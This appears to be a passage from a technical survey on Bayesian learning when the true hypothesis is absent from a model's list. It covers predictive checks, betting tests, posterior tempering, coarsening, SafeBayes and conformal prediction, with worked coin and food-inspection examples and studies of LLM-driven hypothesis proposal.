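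The standard Bayesian reply is that anyone who takes other hypotheses seriously should add them to the list. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could write down every distribution that might be correct, or compute with such a list. They also reject the catch-all as a fix because, even if somebody could calculate its likelihood, including it would change the posteriors substantially, not just correct them slightly. This happened in the inspector's example, where a reserve of 1% moved most of her belief to the catch-all, although a large change was appropriate there.

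In their view, a scientist can reject a model without having a better one. By 1900 physicists knew about anomalies in Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and several other results that Newtonian physics could not explain. They could tell that the theory had to change before anyone had proposed relativity or quantum mechanics.

### Belot, Elga and certainty of success

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Belot (2013) argues that the standard theory forbids a Bayesian from building in self-doubt from the start by giving a positive probability to never finding the truth.

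His main example is an agent that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. After each bit, it states a probability that the whole sequence has some property, such as being constant from some point onwards. No finite number of bits can settle whether it does. The agent succeeds if its probability eventually stays on the correct side of one half. A theorem implies that every such agent, whatever its prior, assigns probability zero to its own failure.

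Now suppose the agent is open-minded, meaning that further data could always push its probability to one half or above, and other data could always push it below. Belot constructs a sequence that defeats it:

1. Show the agent bits that raise its probability to at least one half.
2. Continue with bits that lower it below one half.
3. Go back to step 1.

Some data sequences make the agent change its mind forever, and Belot proves that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. The agent is therefore certain that it will succeed at a task where failure is typical, and Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) reports a similar result for forecasters, who are each certain that their stated probabilities will match the observed frequencies, though they typically do not.

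The argument depends on accepting the topological sense of "typical". Belot notes that a set of points on a number line can be overwhelmingly large in that sense and still have a total length of zero. A Bayesian might answer that we should use probability to measure how much a set of failures matters.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, instead replies that the theorem assumes *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. The rule excludes, for example, a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every ticket has probability zero but some ticket is certain to win. Bayesians who don't think rationality requires the rule can rationally doubt that they will converge. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) adds that Bayesians who use ranges of probabilities can also avoid the theorem's conclusion.

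Without countable additivity, a reasoner also loses some guarantees, and mathematicians are still working out which ones. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) disproves a 2021 theorem meant to state exactly when a strong form of convergence still holds.

Elga's reply is of little direct use to someone building a system. A program that averages finitely many ordinary hypotheses satisfies countable additivity automatically, so it will predict its own success whether or not the truth is on its list. Even an agent that doubted its own success would need a way to tell when it was failing.

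### Predictive checks

Gelman and Shalizi recommend the *posterior predictive check*, which tests whether a fitted model can produce data that look like the real data:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate a chosen summary, the *test statistic*, for the simulated data.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the *p-value*.

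In symbols, if *y* is the real data, *y*ʳᵉᵖ a simulated data set and T the test statistic, with larger values indicating a worse fit, then

p-value = P(T(*y*ʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(*y*) | *y*)

The inspector's posterior is almost entirely on the 20% infection rate, so nearly all her simulations use it. If the statistic is the number of positive dishes, about 3 simulations in 10,000 have five positives. She learns that her list fits the data poorly without having to think of contaminated strips.

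The result of the check depends on which statistic it uses. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times in a row, the number of heads fits a fair coin perfectly. But only 40 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses switch between heads and tails at most once, so a check on the number of switches gives a p-value of about 1 in 26,000.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to p-values because a graph can show in which direction a model is wrong. In a study of American voters, Gelman's team first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state, but graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that the effect varied. When they allowed for this in the model, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. In another study, they assumed that redrawing electoral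 districts shifted the advantage between parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that redrawing mainly reduced the existing bias, whichever party it favoured.

Posterior predictive checks can be weak because they use the same data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. Suppose the inspector's list had contained every infection rate from 0% to 100%, all equally probable. After five positives, her posterior would favour high rates, and five simulated dishes would all be positive 6/11 of the time. A p-value of 55% would give her no reason to suspect contaminated strips. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that statisticians dispute whether these checks have too little power, but point out that both sides want a way to reject a model without naming an alternative.

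### Betting against the whole list

Another kind of test uses the listed hypotheses to set betting odds. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each dish, divides all her money between "positive" and "negative". If a hypothesis gives a result probability *p*, each dollar bet on that result returns 1/*p* dollars if it occurs. If the hypothesis is true, these odds are fair and the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence against the hypothesis.

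Suppose the bettor spreads her belief evenly over all infection rates from 0% to 100%. Her bets then follow Laplace's rule of succession. She stakes half her money on "positive" for the first dish, two thirds for the second if the first was positive, and so on. She keeps a separate account for each of the two hypotheses.

| Positive dishes so far | Share staked on the latest positive | Money at the 20% hypothesis's odds | Money at the 1% hypothesis's odds |
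|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2.50 | $50 |
| 2 | 2/3 | $8.33 | $3,333 |
| 3 | 3/4 | $31.25 | $250,000 |
| 4 | 4/5 | $125 | $20 million |
| 5 | 5/6 | $521 | $1.7 billion |

The test uses the smaller account, which after five dishes is

(1/6)/0.00032 ≈ 521

The numerator is the probability the bettor gave to the whole sequence, and the denominator is the highest likelihood of any listed hypothesis. Her bets have returned at least 521 to 1 against each of the two hypotheses.

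The error guarantee comes from a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Someone who bets at fair odds and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying her money by 100. An account's odds are fair if its hypothesis is true. At a 20% infection rate, for example, the first bet turns $1 into $2.50 with probability 20% and into $0.625 with probability 80%, which averages $1. If either listed hypothesis is true, the smaller account can reach $100 only if the true hypothesis's account does, so the chance of a false alarm at $100 is at most 1%, however long the inspector continues. In this case the alarm goes off at the fourth dish.

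To get the odds that the list is wrong, the inspector has to multiply the 521 by the prior odds, which depend on the reserve. A reserve of 1% gives the catch-all the same 91% probability as before, but a reserve of one in a million would give it only about 0.1%. A betting test lets a designer set an alarm without choosing a reserve, but the designer still has to choose the bets, which is the same problem as choosing the catch-all's likelihood. The inspector would have ended with $98 if she had spread her money evenly over the 32 possible sequences, and with $3,125 if she had bet everything on contaminated strips.

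### What the tests miss and what they cost

A betting test detects only the patterns that somebody bets on. Suppose every fifth dish is positive. No rate of independent infection explains this regularity, but the overall rate is 20%, and after 100 dishes the inspector's bettor would have only about 10 cents of her dollar left. If she had bet half of the dollar on the exact pattern, that half would have grown to more than 10²¹ dollars, but she would have had to think of that pattern. Putnam's argument also applies to bettors. For any computable betting strategy, there is a computable sequence on which it never makes money at fair-coin odds.

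Some errors can't be detected from the available data. Contaminated test strips and a kitchen that infects every dish would both make every strip positive, so testing more dishes can't distinguish them. The inspector needs a different experiment, such as testing a sterile plate.

A test may also reject a hypothesis because of an error that doesn't matter. If the true infection rate is 22%, and 2,200 of 10,000 dishes are positive, the bettor has about $2,000, which clearly refutes the 20% hypothesis. But the difference is unlikely to affect what the inspector does about the restaurant. Gelman and Shalizi say that with enough data they could reject any model in social science, so they design checks to find the errors that would spoil the conclusions they care about.

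Repeating a check can produce false alarms. If an inspector uses a 5% p-value threshold at 20 separate restaurants where one of her hypotheses is true, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. Someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every toss of a fair coin will eventually see it fall below 5%. A betting test lets someone check one system continuously, but it is less sensitive. The five positives have a p-value of 1 in 3,125, while the bettor's $521 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1 in 521. The guarantee also applies to each test separately, so a company that sets the alarm at $100 and monitors 1,000 systems that each have a true hypothesis on their list could get up to ten false alarms on average.

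When an alarm leads someone to add a hypothesis, the next test should start over with $1 and use only new observations, because the added hypothesis may have been tailored to the old ones.

### When an agent abandons a wrong model

In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, the economist Ba (2021) studies an agent who suspects her model may be wrong but compares it only with a rival model. At each step she chooses an action using her current model, sees the outcome, and calculates the *Bayes factor*, which is the likelihood of all outcomes so far under the rival divided by their likelihood under her current model. She switches to the rival if the Bayes factor exceeds a fixed threshold above 1. If the inspector's current model is the 20% infection rate and the rival is contaminated strips, each positive dish multiplies the Bayes factor by 5. With a threshold of 100, the inspector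 would switch after three positive dishes, when the factor reaches 125.

In Ba's setting, the agent's actions determine what data she gets. If the inspector closes the restaurant after the second dish, the factor stays at 25 and she keeps the wrong model. Ba finds that a wrong model can last forever, even against a rival that is exactly right, if and only if it can lead the agent into a *self-confirming equilibrium* and she has a positive chance of staying there once she is near it. In such an equilibrium, her model perfectly predicts the results of her chosen action, and that action is the best one according to the model. The model may still be badly wrong about actions she never takes.

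For example, an investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market stays out and sees nothing that contradicts her, while an extremely optimistic investor trades and gradually learns the truth. Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to last than underconfidence. An overconfident person may blame disappointing results on a teammate, and that belief reinforces itself, whereas an underconfident person's corresponding belief tends to correct itself.

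Ba also proves that some rival will make the agent abandon her model unless her prior is already concentrated near the self-confirming belief. If she compares her model with an unlimited number of rivals at once, she may abandon even a true model, because some rival will overfit the data. Ba's remedy is to limit the number of rivals and raise the threshold accordingly.

### A robot that discounts puzzling corrections

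A robot that learns from people can adjust how much it learns from each correction. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that learns what people want from the way they push it. The robot's hypotheses are weightings of a few features, such as the arm's height above the table and the angle of the cup it carries. Suppose somebody pushes the arm away from a laptop, but no feature measures the distance to the laptop. A standard learner will fit the push to the features it has, and may infer that the person wants the cup carried higher.

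Their robot uses a common model of human choice, in which people prefer better actions but sometimes make mistakes. A parameter β measures how well a person's action fits the robot's hypotheses. To estimate β, the robot compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. A hard sideways push that hardly affects height or angle looks very inefficient, so β is low.

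A low β weakens the update from a push. Suppose the push scores 2 units of reward higher under one weighting than under another. In a simple version of the model, the push multiplies the odds in favor of the first weighting by e^(2β), which is about 55 if β is 2 but only 1.2 if β is 0.1. In experiments, weakening the update reduced what the robot wrongly learned when it lacked the relevant feature.

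A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, since the person may have pushed clumsily. β can also be high when a feature is missing. If people always lift the arm when they move it away from the laptop, height explains the correction well, and the robot confidently learns a preference about height instead of distance from the laptop.

### Research agents that propose new hypotheses

Language models can now suggest hypotheses when a list fails, but the surrounding system has to detect the failure. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) built a team of language-model agents that try to discover physical laws. Their prompts tell the model to give a "posterior" over the candidates it has considered, with probabilities that add up to 1. Unless the model lists "none of these" as a candidate, it cannot assign any probability to laws it has not considered. The damage is limited because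 ordinary code, rather than a language model, scores the proposed laws.

The same system does include a useful diagnosis for an agent that has stopped improving. Code calculates whether the data can determine the parameters of the agent's current model, and returns one of three verdicts:

- The data are sufficient, so the agent should keep searching.
- A better experiment of the same kind would help.
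- No experiment of that kind can help.

In one test on a drug model, it recommended adding an intravenous dose because oral doses alone could not separate two of the parameters. The inspector needs this kind of advice when she can't tell contaminated strips from infected food. The first verdict applied to 60 of 62 standard systems of equations with unknown constants, and each of the other verdicts applied to one. But the calculation starts from the agent's proposed model. If that model leaves out a mechanism, the data may determine all the model's parameters and still be unable to reveal the missing mechanism.

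*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that looks for new hypotheses when a predictive check fails. The system keeps a pool of models weighted by Bayes' theorem and chooses experiments for which their predictions differ. If the best model predicts a new experiment badly, or fits the existing data badly, a language model proposes alternatives. The system then scores these on all the data, renormalizes the weights and keeps the best.

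Murphy tested the system on simulated chemical reactions, where it had to find a formula for the reaction rate. In one example it found the correct formula after 15 experiments, with an error of 0.002 (the pass mark was 0.05). In another, the rate followed a power law, but the system settled on a formula that levels off at high concentrations, with an error of 0.115. A competing system's error on that reaction was 0.018. A check can reveal that the pool of hypotheses is inadequate, but the next hypothesis proposed may also be wrong.

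Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, tested such a loop in a setting where they could verify every answer. A program had to learn invented words from a speaker who described simple scenes, which varied in shape, colour, motion and number of objects. The program started with 32 possible meanings for each word, such as "red and fast". After each scene, it deleted every meaning that disagreed with the speaker's use of the word. The speaker made no errors, so if the program deleted all 32 meanings, the true one could not have been on the list.

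Two words had meanings outside the list. The speaker used one when a scene had more objects than the previous scene, and the other for a triangle with an odd number or a circle with an even number. When a word's list became empty, a language model received the record and proposed up to five new rules. The program discarded any rule that conflicted with an earlier scene. It accepted a remaining rule only if the rule correctly predicted the speaker's words in four new scenes, with each prediction recorded in advance.

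| Source of new rules | Runs that learned the first word | Runs that learned the second word | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 72% |
| Rules written by hand | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 100% |

No run ended with a wrong meaning accepted. Only about 11% of Haiku's usable proposals agreed with the record, so much of this result came from testing the proposals. With no errors in sixty attempts, each model's error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

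If the speaker makes errors, they can delete a true meaning from the list, so an empty list no longer proves that the truth was missing from the start. In a separate test with the original kind of words, Cordella and Cappelli made the speaker randomly add or omit words. With a 2% error rate per word, the program still accepted no wrong meanings, but it learned only 3.5 of six words on average, down from 4.7. With a 10% error rate, it learned 1.2 and accepted five wrong meanings in 50 runs.

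The language model also had to write its rules in a small formal language that the designers had chosen, which allowed numerical comparisons and "either … or" rules. Once, Sonnet wrote a kind of rule that this language did not allow, and the program that checked the proposals crashed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces research on this problem back to the discovery programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and considers it still unresolved how a machine can add concepts to its language that its designers did not specify.

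## Updating beliefs with a model known to be wrong

A designer may learn from a failed check that the list of hypotheses is inadequate but have nothing better to add. The system then has to keep learning with hypotheses that are all false. Bayes' theorem still produces a posterior, and statisticians understand fairly well what it converges to. They have also developed several ways to make it less confident.

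### Convergence to the closest hypothesis

Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only "40% heads" and "70% heads", with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 40% by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3. After 50 heads and 50 tails the odds are

(0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ × (0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 793

or about 800 to 1. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1. The system is now practically certain of a false hypothesis and will go on forecasting heads with a probability of 40%.

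With "70% heads" and "30% heads" on the list, as in the previous section, belief never settled because both hypotheses were equally far from the truth. Here one is closer. The relevant distance is *relative entropy*, which measures how badly one distribution, *q*, predicts data drawn from another, *p*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

This is the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting with *q* when *p* is true. For the fair coin, it is 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% hypothesis. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.067, to the log odds, and e^(100 × 0.0668) gives the same 793.

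Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this happens generally. If the observations are independent and no hypothesis is true, then under some technical conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart later extended the result to much larger model classes. These results describe the long run, and a short run can favour a different hypothesis. For example, a fair coin gives 56 or more heads in 100 tosses about 14% of the time, and the odds then favour the 70% hypothesis.

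Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved a version of this result for data in which each observation may depend on the whole past. His example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are processes that remember only a fixed number of recent bits, and all of them are wrong, because once a run of ones is longer than the memory, the remembered bits don't show whether its length so far is odd or even. A longer memory always gets closer, so belief keeps moving towards longer memories. Shalizi's conditions concern how well the prior suits the process that generates the data. He found no way to guarantee convergence from the prior alone, so a designer can't be sure of it before knowing something about the data.

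It may seem odd to give probabilities to hypotheses that everyone knows are false. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews an interpretation that avoids the oddity. The posterior is the distribution *Q* over hypotheses that minimizes

(total log loss of the hypotheses, averaged over *Q*) + D(*Q* ‖ prior)

The first term rewards fitting the data and the second rewards staying near the prior. Neither requires any hypothesis to be true. On this reading, odds of 800 to 1 indicate which of the two hypotheses predicts better, and shouldn't be treated as the odds that the coin lands heads 40% of the time.

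### Raising the likelihood to a power

The most common repair is to *temper* the likelihood by raising it to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With a power of 1 the system does standard updating, and with a power of 0 it never learns. With a power of 0.1, the odds after 100 tosses are 793^0.1, or about 2 to 1. The system in effect counts every ten tosses as one, so it takes ten times as many tosses to reach the same false certainty, with odds of about 800 to 1 after 1,000 tosses.

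Tempering works best when the hypotheses are right about the quantity of interest and wrong only about the noise. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, use the example of estimating an average from measurements whose assumed standard deviation, σ, differs from the true one, σ*. The posterior settles on the right average but has the wrong width. If the true noise is twice what the model assumes, a 95% interval contains the average only 67% of the time. Raising the likelihood to the power (σ/σ*)², here one quarter, doubles the interval's width and restores the coverage to exactly 95%.

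Jewson points out that raising the likelihood to a single power can't correct every parameter at once. Suppose a system estimates two averages from two instruments, and only the first is noisier than assumed. The first estimate needs a power of one quarter, while the second needs a power of 1. Newer methods adjust the posterior's width separately for each parameter but don't move its centre.

### The coarsened posterior

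Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, derive a power that falls as data accumulate. They imagine that one of the hypotheses generated a set of ideal data, which something then corrupted slightly before anyone recorded them. Standard updating asks how probable it is that a hypothesis would produce exactly the recorded data. Their *coarsened* posterior asks how probable it is that it would produce data close to them, as measured by relative entropy. Since nobody knows how large the corruption is, they give its size an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with power

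α/(α + *n*)

after *n* observations. The data then never count for more than α observations in total. The table shows the odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis when exactly half the tosses are heads.

| Tosses | Standard updating | Power of 0.1 | Coarsened, α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 793 | 1.9 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁹ | 793 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 10²⁹⁰ | 10²⁹ | 28 |

With α = 50, the odds approach about 28 to 1 and never pass it.

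The designer chooses α by deciding how large an error to tolerate. For hypotheses near a fair coin, Miller and Dunson suggest α = 1/(2ε²), where ε is how far corruption might shift the share of heads. An α of 50 corresponds to a shift of 10 percentage points, which is the distance between the 40% hypothesis and the fair coin.

In the paper's example, experimenters want to know whether a coin is fair or has some other, unknown rate of heads. They tolerate a shift of 2 percentage points, so α is 1,250. Suppose 51% of 100,000 tosses are heads. With equal priors, standard updating gives "fair" a probability of about 1 in 2 million, while the coarsened posterior gives it about 96%. If 56% of the tosses are heads, well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened posterior for "fair" is about 0.4%.

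They also applied the method to counting groups in data drawn from two lopsided groups, using a model that assumed bell-shaped ones. Standard updating favoured more and more groups as the sample grew, because fitting each lopsided group took several bell curves. The coarsened posterior settled on two groups.

The method's drawback is that uncertainty remains even when the model is right. If the coin did land heads 40% of the time, 100 typical tosses would give odds of about 200 million to 1 under standard updating and 600 to 1 under coarsening. This drawback seems small here, but it would be larger for hypotheses that are harder to tell apart.

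### SafeBayes

A designer who can't say how large the error might be needs to choose the power from the data. Peter Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of powers between 0 and 1 and scores each as follows:

1. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
2. Draw one hypothesis at random from that posterior, and find its log loss on the next observation. Take the average over all possible draws.
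3. Add up these averages over the whole data set.

The power with the lowest total is selected. A more obvious score would be the log loss of the system's actual forecast, which averages the hypotheses' probabilities before taking the logarithm. The two scores differ most when the posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree. If belief in the coin example is split evenly between 40% and 70%, the averaged forecast is 55% heads. Its expected log loss on a fair coin is 0.698 per toss (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.714 for the best single hypothesis and 0.747 for a hypothesis drawn at random.

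A mixture of false hypotheses can predict better than any one of them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call this *hypercompression* and show how it can do damage. In their main experiment, a system had to predict a number Y from up to 50 other numbers. Only the first four mattered, and each contributed one tenth of its value to Y. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they set Y and all the predictors to exactly zero. If it landed tails, they drew the predictors at random and added noise to Y. The model was misspecified because it assumed the same amount of noise at every point. But it contained the correct formula for the average of Y, using four predictors, and this was also the hypothesis closest to the true distribution in relative entropy.

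Standard updating nevertheless favoured formulas with many more predictors. For roughly the first 100 data points, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best formula, and it was overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the experimenters allowed 100 predictors instead of 50. The complicated formulas in a mixture can agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, so the mixture imitates noise that varies from place to place. The mixture therefore gets a good log loss although the individual formulas are poor.

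SafeBayes soon settled on four predictors. It needed about twice as many data points as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than standard updating in this experiment. Several common alternatives, including cross-validation for choosing the number of predictors, also had serious trouble with the misspecified data, as did choosing the power by Bayesian methods.

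The paper calls its set-up "evilly chosen" and leaves open how often real data behave this way. One standard prior worked in this set-up but failed when the data contained a larger share of zero points. The experiment still shows that convergence to the closest hypothesis can be very slow even in an ordinary regression.

SafeBayes would help little in the coin example, however. The expected loss of a randomly drawn hypothesis is lowest when all belief is on 40%, and standard updating gets there fastest, so SafeBayes would tend to choose a power near 1. It helps a system find the closest hypothesis but doesn't make the system less confident in that hypothesis once found.

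### Comparing ways to choose the power

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods:

- Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker match the information that the system expects to gain from the data to what it would gain if the model were correct.
- Simon Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's spread to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data.
- Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin resample the data many times and adjust the power until 95% regions contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

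The test was whether a 95% region contained the right values in 95% of simulated data sets. All four methods did well when the misspecification was mild or the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. When the size of the noise depended strongly on one of the predictors, only Syring and Martin's method reached 95%. It is the only one designed for that goal, and it takes more computation than some of the others. In another test, the model had the wrong shape of curve, and all four methods failed once the error was severe, since widening a region doesn't help much if its centre keeps moving away from the right answer.

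Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, studied how the chosen power changes as data accumulate. They simulated a regression in which the model omitted one of three predictors. With SafeBayes, the power stayed roughly constant. With a form of cross-validation that scores the whole forecast, it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, much like coarsening, probably because a posterior that stays wide also widens the forecasts, which makes up for the variation the missing predictor would have explained. They also proved that a power can shrink too fast. If it falls as quickly as 1/*n*, the posterior need not approach a bell curve around the best estimate, and if it falls as quickly as 1/√*n*, the posterior's average can differ noticeably from that estimate.

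These differences may matter less for prediction than for estimating parameters. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that any fixed power gives nearly the same forecasts once the sample is large enough. In the coin example, powers of 0.1 and 1 both lead to a forecast of 40% heads after 10,000 tosses. A designer therefore can't expect a fixed power to correct a biased forecast, though tempering can still improve forecasts in small samples. The theorem doesn't cover coarsening, under which belief never settles completely.

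A designer also cannot always use a predictive check to find the right power. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) analyses a proposal to choose the power using the check's p-value. In a standard regression with known noise, that p-value is the same for every power. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) offers a newer method. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that existing methods pursue different goals. A designer therefore has to decide first whether the system needs accurate intervals, good forecasts or the closest hypothesis.

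### Posteriors that aim at prediction

A more radical criticism is that a system shouldn't settle on one hypothesis at all when none of them fits. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, observe that physicists do not become surer of a theory by collecting more of the data it can't explain. They change one thing in the formula that standard updating minimizes. In place of the average log loss of the individual hypotheses, they use the log loss of the averaged forecast:

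(log loss of the forecast averaged over *Q*) + D(*Q* ‖ prior)

For the fair coin, the weights approach two thirds on 40% and one third on 70%, because

⅔ × 40% + ⅓ × 70% = 50%

The forecast becomes exactly right, and the weights stay spread out however many tosses the system sees. If one of the hypotheses were true, all the weight would move to it, as in standard updating. McLatchie and colleagues prove that forecasts made this way eventually beat those of standard and tempered updating whenever some mixture predicts better than any hypothesis alone. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same kind of posterior to test whether a model is wrong.

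This is nearly the opposite of SafeBayes, which penalizes a posterior for relying on mixtures. The better choice depends on what the system is for. Someone who only wants to forecast the next toss should prefer the mixture. But in a problem like the regression experiment, it may be unclear from a mixture which four predictors matter, even when its forecasts are excellent. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard updating is fine for a user who cares only about log loss.

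The weights in the new posterior are not probabilities that a hypothesis is true, and a weight of one third on "70% heads" doesn't mean that a third of the tosses came from such a coin. There is no simple rule for updating the weights, so the system has to recompute them from the full data when a new observation arrives. The mixture can also only combine the hypotheses on the list. If the list had only "40% heads" and "45% heads", all the weight would move to 45%. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the weights would still be two thirds and one third, and the system would forecast 50% for every toss despite the pattern.

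### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, drops the posterior and attaches a guarantee to the system's predictions instead. It can be added to any model, right or wrong. The simplest version needs some labelled examples that the designer didn't use for training. To get 90% coverage with 99 such examples:

1. Give each example a score for how badly the model fits its correct label, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave that label.
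2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The output is a set of labels, such as "cat or dog", that contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%. This holds because the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but its sets will be large.

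The argument assumes that the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new examples is equally probable. This fails if the camera changes, or if the system's own actions affect what it sees next. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version without this assumption. It makes the sets larger after each miss and smaller after each success, which forces the long-run share of misses towards 10% for any data. But the misses can still cluster after a long run of good sets, when the user most needs a warning.

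The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 90% of photos show cats and 10% show dogs, a system that is always right about cats and always wrong about dogs has 90% coverage. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of test examples too, so with 99 examples, the actual coverage of a particular system typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

The most serious limit for a system with an incomplete list of labels is that its sets of labels can't include the correct label when that label is unlisted. If 12% of photos show animals not on the list, the sets can include the correct label for at most 88% of photos. The designer would discover this only if the test examples included such animals, correctly marked as unlisted.

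Conformal prediction also provides no way to judge hypotheses. For the fair coin, the only prediction set with 90% coverage is "heads or tails". That set is correct and less misleading than a confident forecast of 40%, but it doesn't help anyone decide between explanations or learn what the coin will do in the long run.

### When the closest hypothesis is the wrong one to use

None of these methods adds a hypothesis to the model class. After five positive strips, standard updating gave the food inspector odds of 3.2 million to 1 that the infection rate was 20% and not 1%. A power of 0.1 reduces them to about 4.5 to 1, which is much less misleading, but the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated still has a probability of zero. Coarsening with α = 50 hardly helps, because with only five observations its power is 0.91 and the odds are still about 820,000 to 1. It guards against small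 errors that build up over a large sample, so it does little about a large error in a sample of five.

The hypothesis that predicts best can also lead to worse decisions than one that predicts badly. Suppose somebody offers the system a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the fair coin lands heads. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average. A system that has settled on a 40% chance of heads would refuse it, while one that believed the less accurate 70% hypothesis would buy it.

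The hypothesis with the lowest relative entropy can be one that most people would call further from the truth. Suppose a coin always lands heads, but the person recording the tosses makes one mistake in a thousand, and the only hypotheses on the list are "always heads" and "half heads". A single recorded tail gives "always heads" a likelihood of zero, so all belief moves to "half heads". Tempering can't prevent this, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The best remedy is to include recording errors in the hypothesis.

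If that isn't practical, the designer can replace log loss with a measure that penalises single surprises less severely. Jewson reviews many such measures. With squared error, over 1,000 tosses with one recorded tail, "always heads" has a total loss of 1 and "half heads" has a total loss of 250. But the scale of such a loss is arbitrary. If the posterior is proportional to prior × e^(−loss), the odds in favour of "always heads" are e²⁴⁹ to 1. If the designer divides all losses by 100, the odds are about 12 to 1. So the designer again has to choose a number that plays the same role as the power.

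Changing the loss can also focus the posterior on the quantity that matters. Wu and Martin give a medical example, in which researchers want to know how much a measurement such as blood pressure must improve before patients feel better. In the test with the wrong shape of curve, fitting the curve to all the data and then reading this threshold off it failed with every method of choosing the power. When the researchers scored each possible threshold by how many patients it misclassified, and chose the power by Syring and Martin's method, the 95% intervals reached their target. SafeBayes chose too large a power here, and its intervals were too narrow. A designer can use this approach only if they know in advance which quantity matters. The problem is milder for ordinary regression that assumes constant noise, because the closest hypothesis in relative entropy also has the smallest squared error.

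If the system's actions affect its data, there may be no single closest hypothesis. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that the agent's belief then concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest given how often it has taken each action. Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins and wrongly assumes that they have the same chance of heads, either 40% or 70%. Coin A actually lands heads 50% of the time and coin B 60%, so tosses of A favour the 40% hypothesis and tosses of B favour the 70% one. If the agent's payoffs lead it to toss B when it believes 40% and A when it believes 70%, each belief makes it toss the coin that favours the other hypothesis. The agent keeps switching forever, and in the long run it tosses B about 53% of the time. The paper also describes cases in which the long-run share of each action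 never settles.

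## Choosing actions when the true hypothesis may be missing

Detecting that its list of hypotheses is incomplete makes a system safer only if the system then acts differently. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had put her in a category for unknown objects several times, but this did not make the car slow down.

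### The "other" category in the Tempe crash

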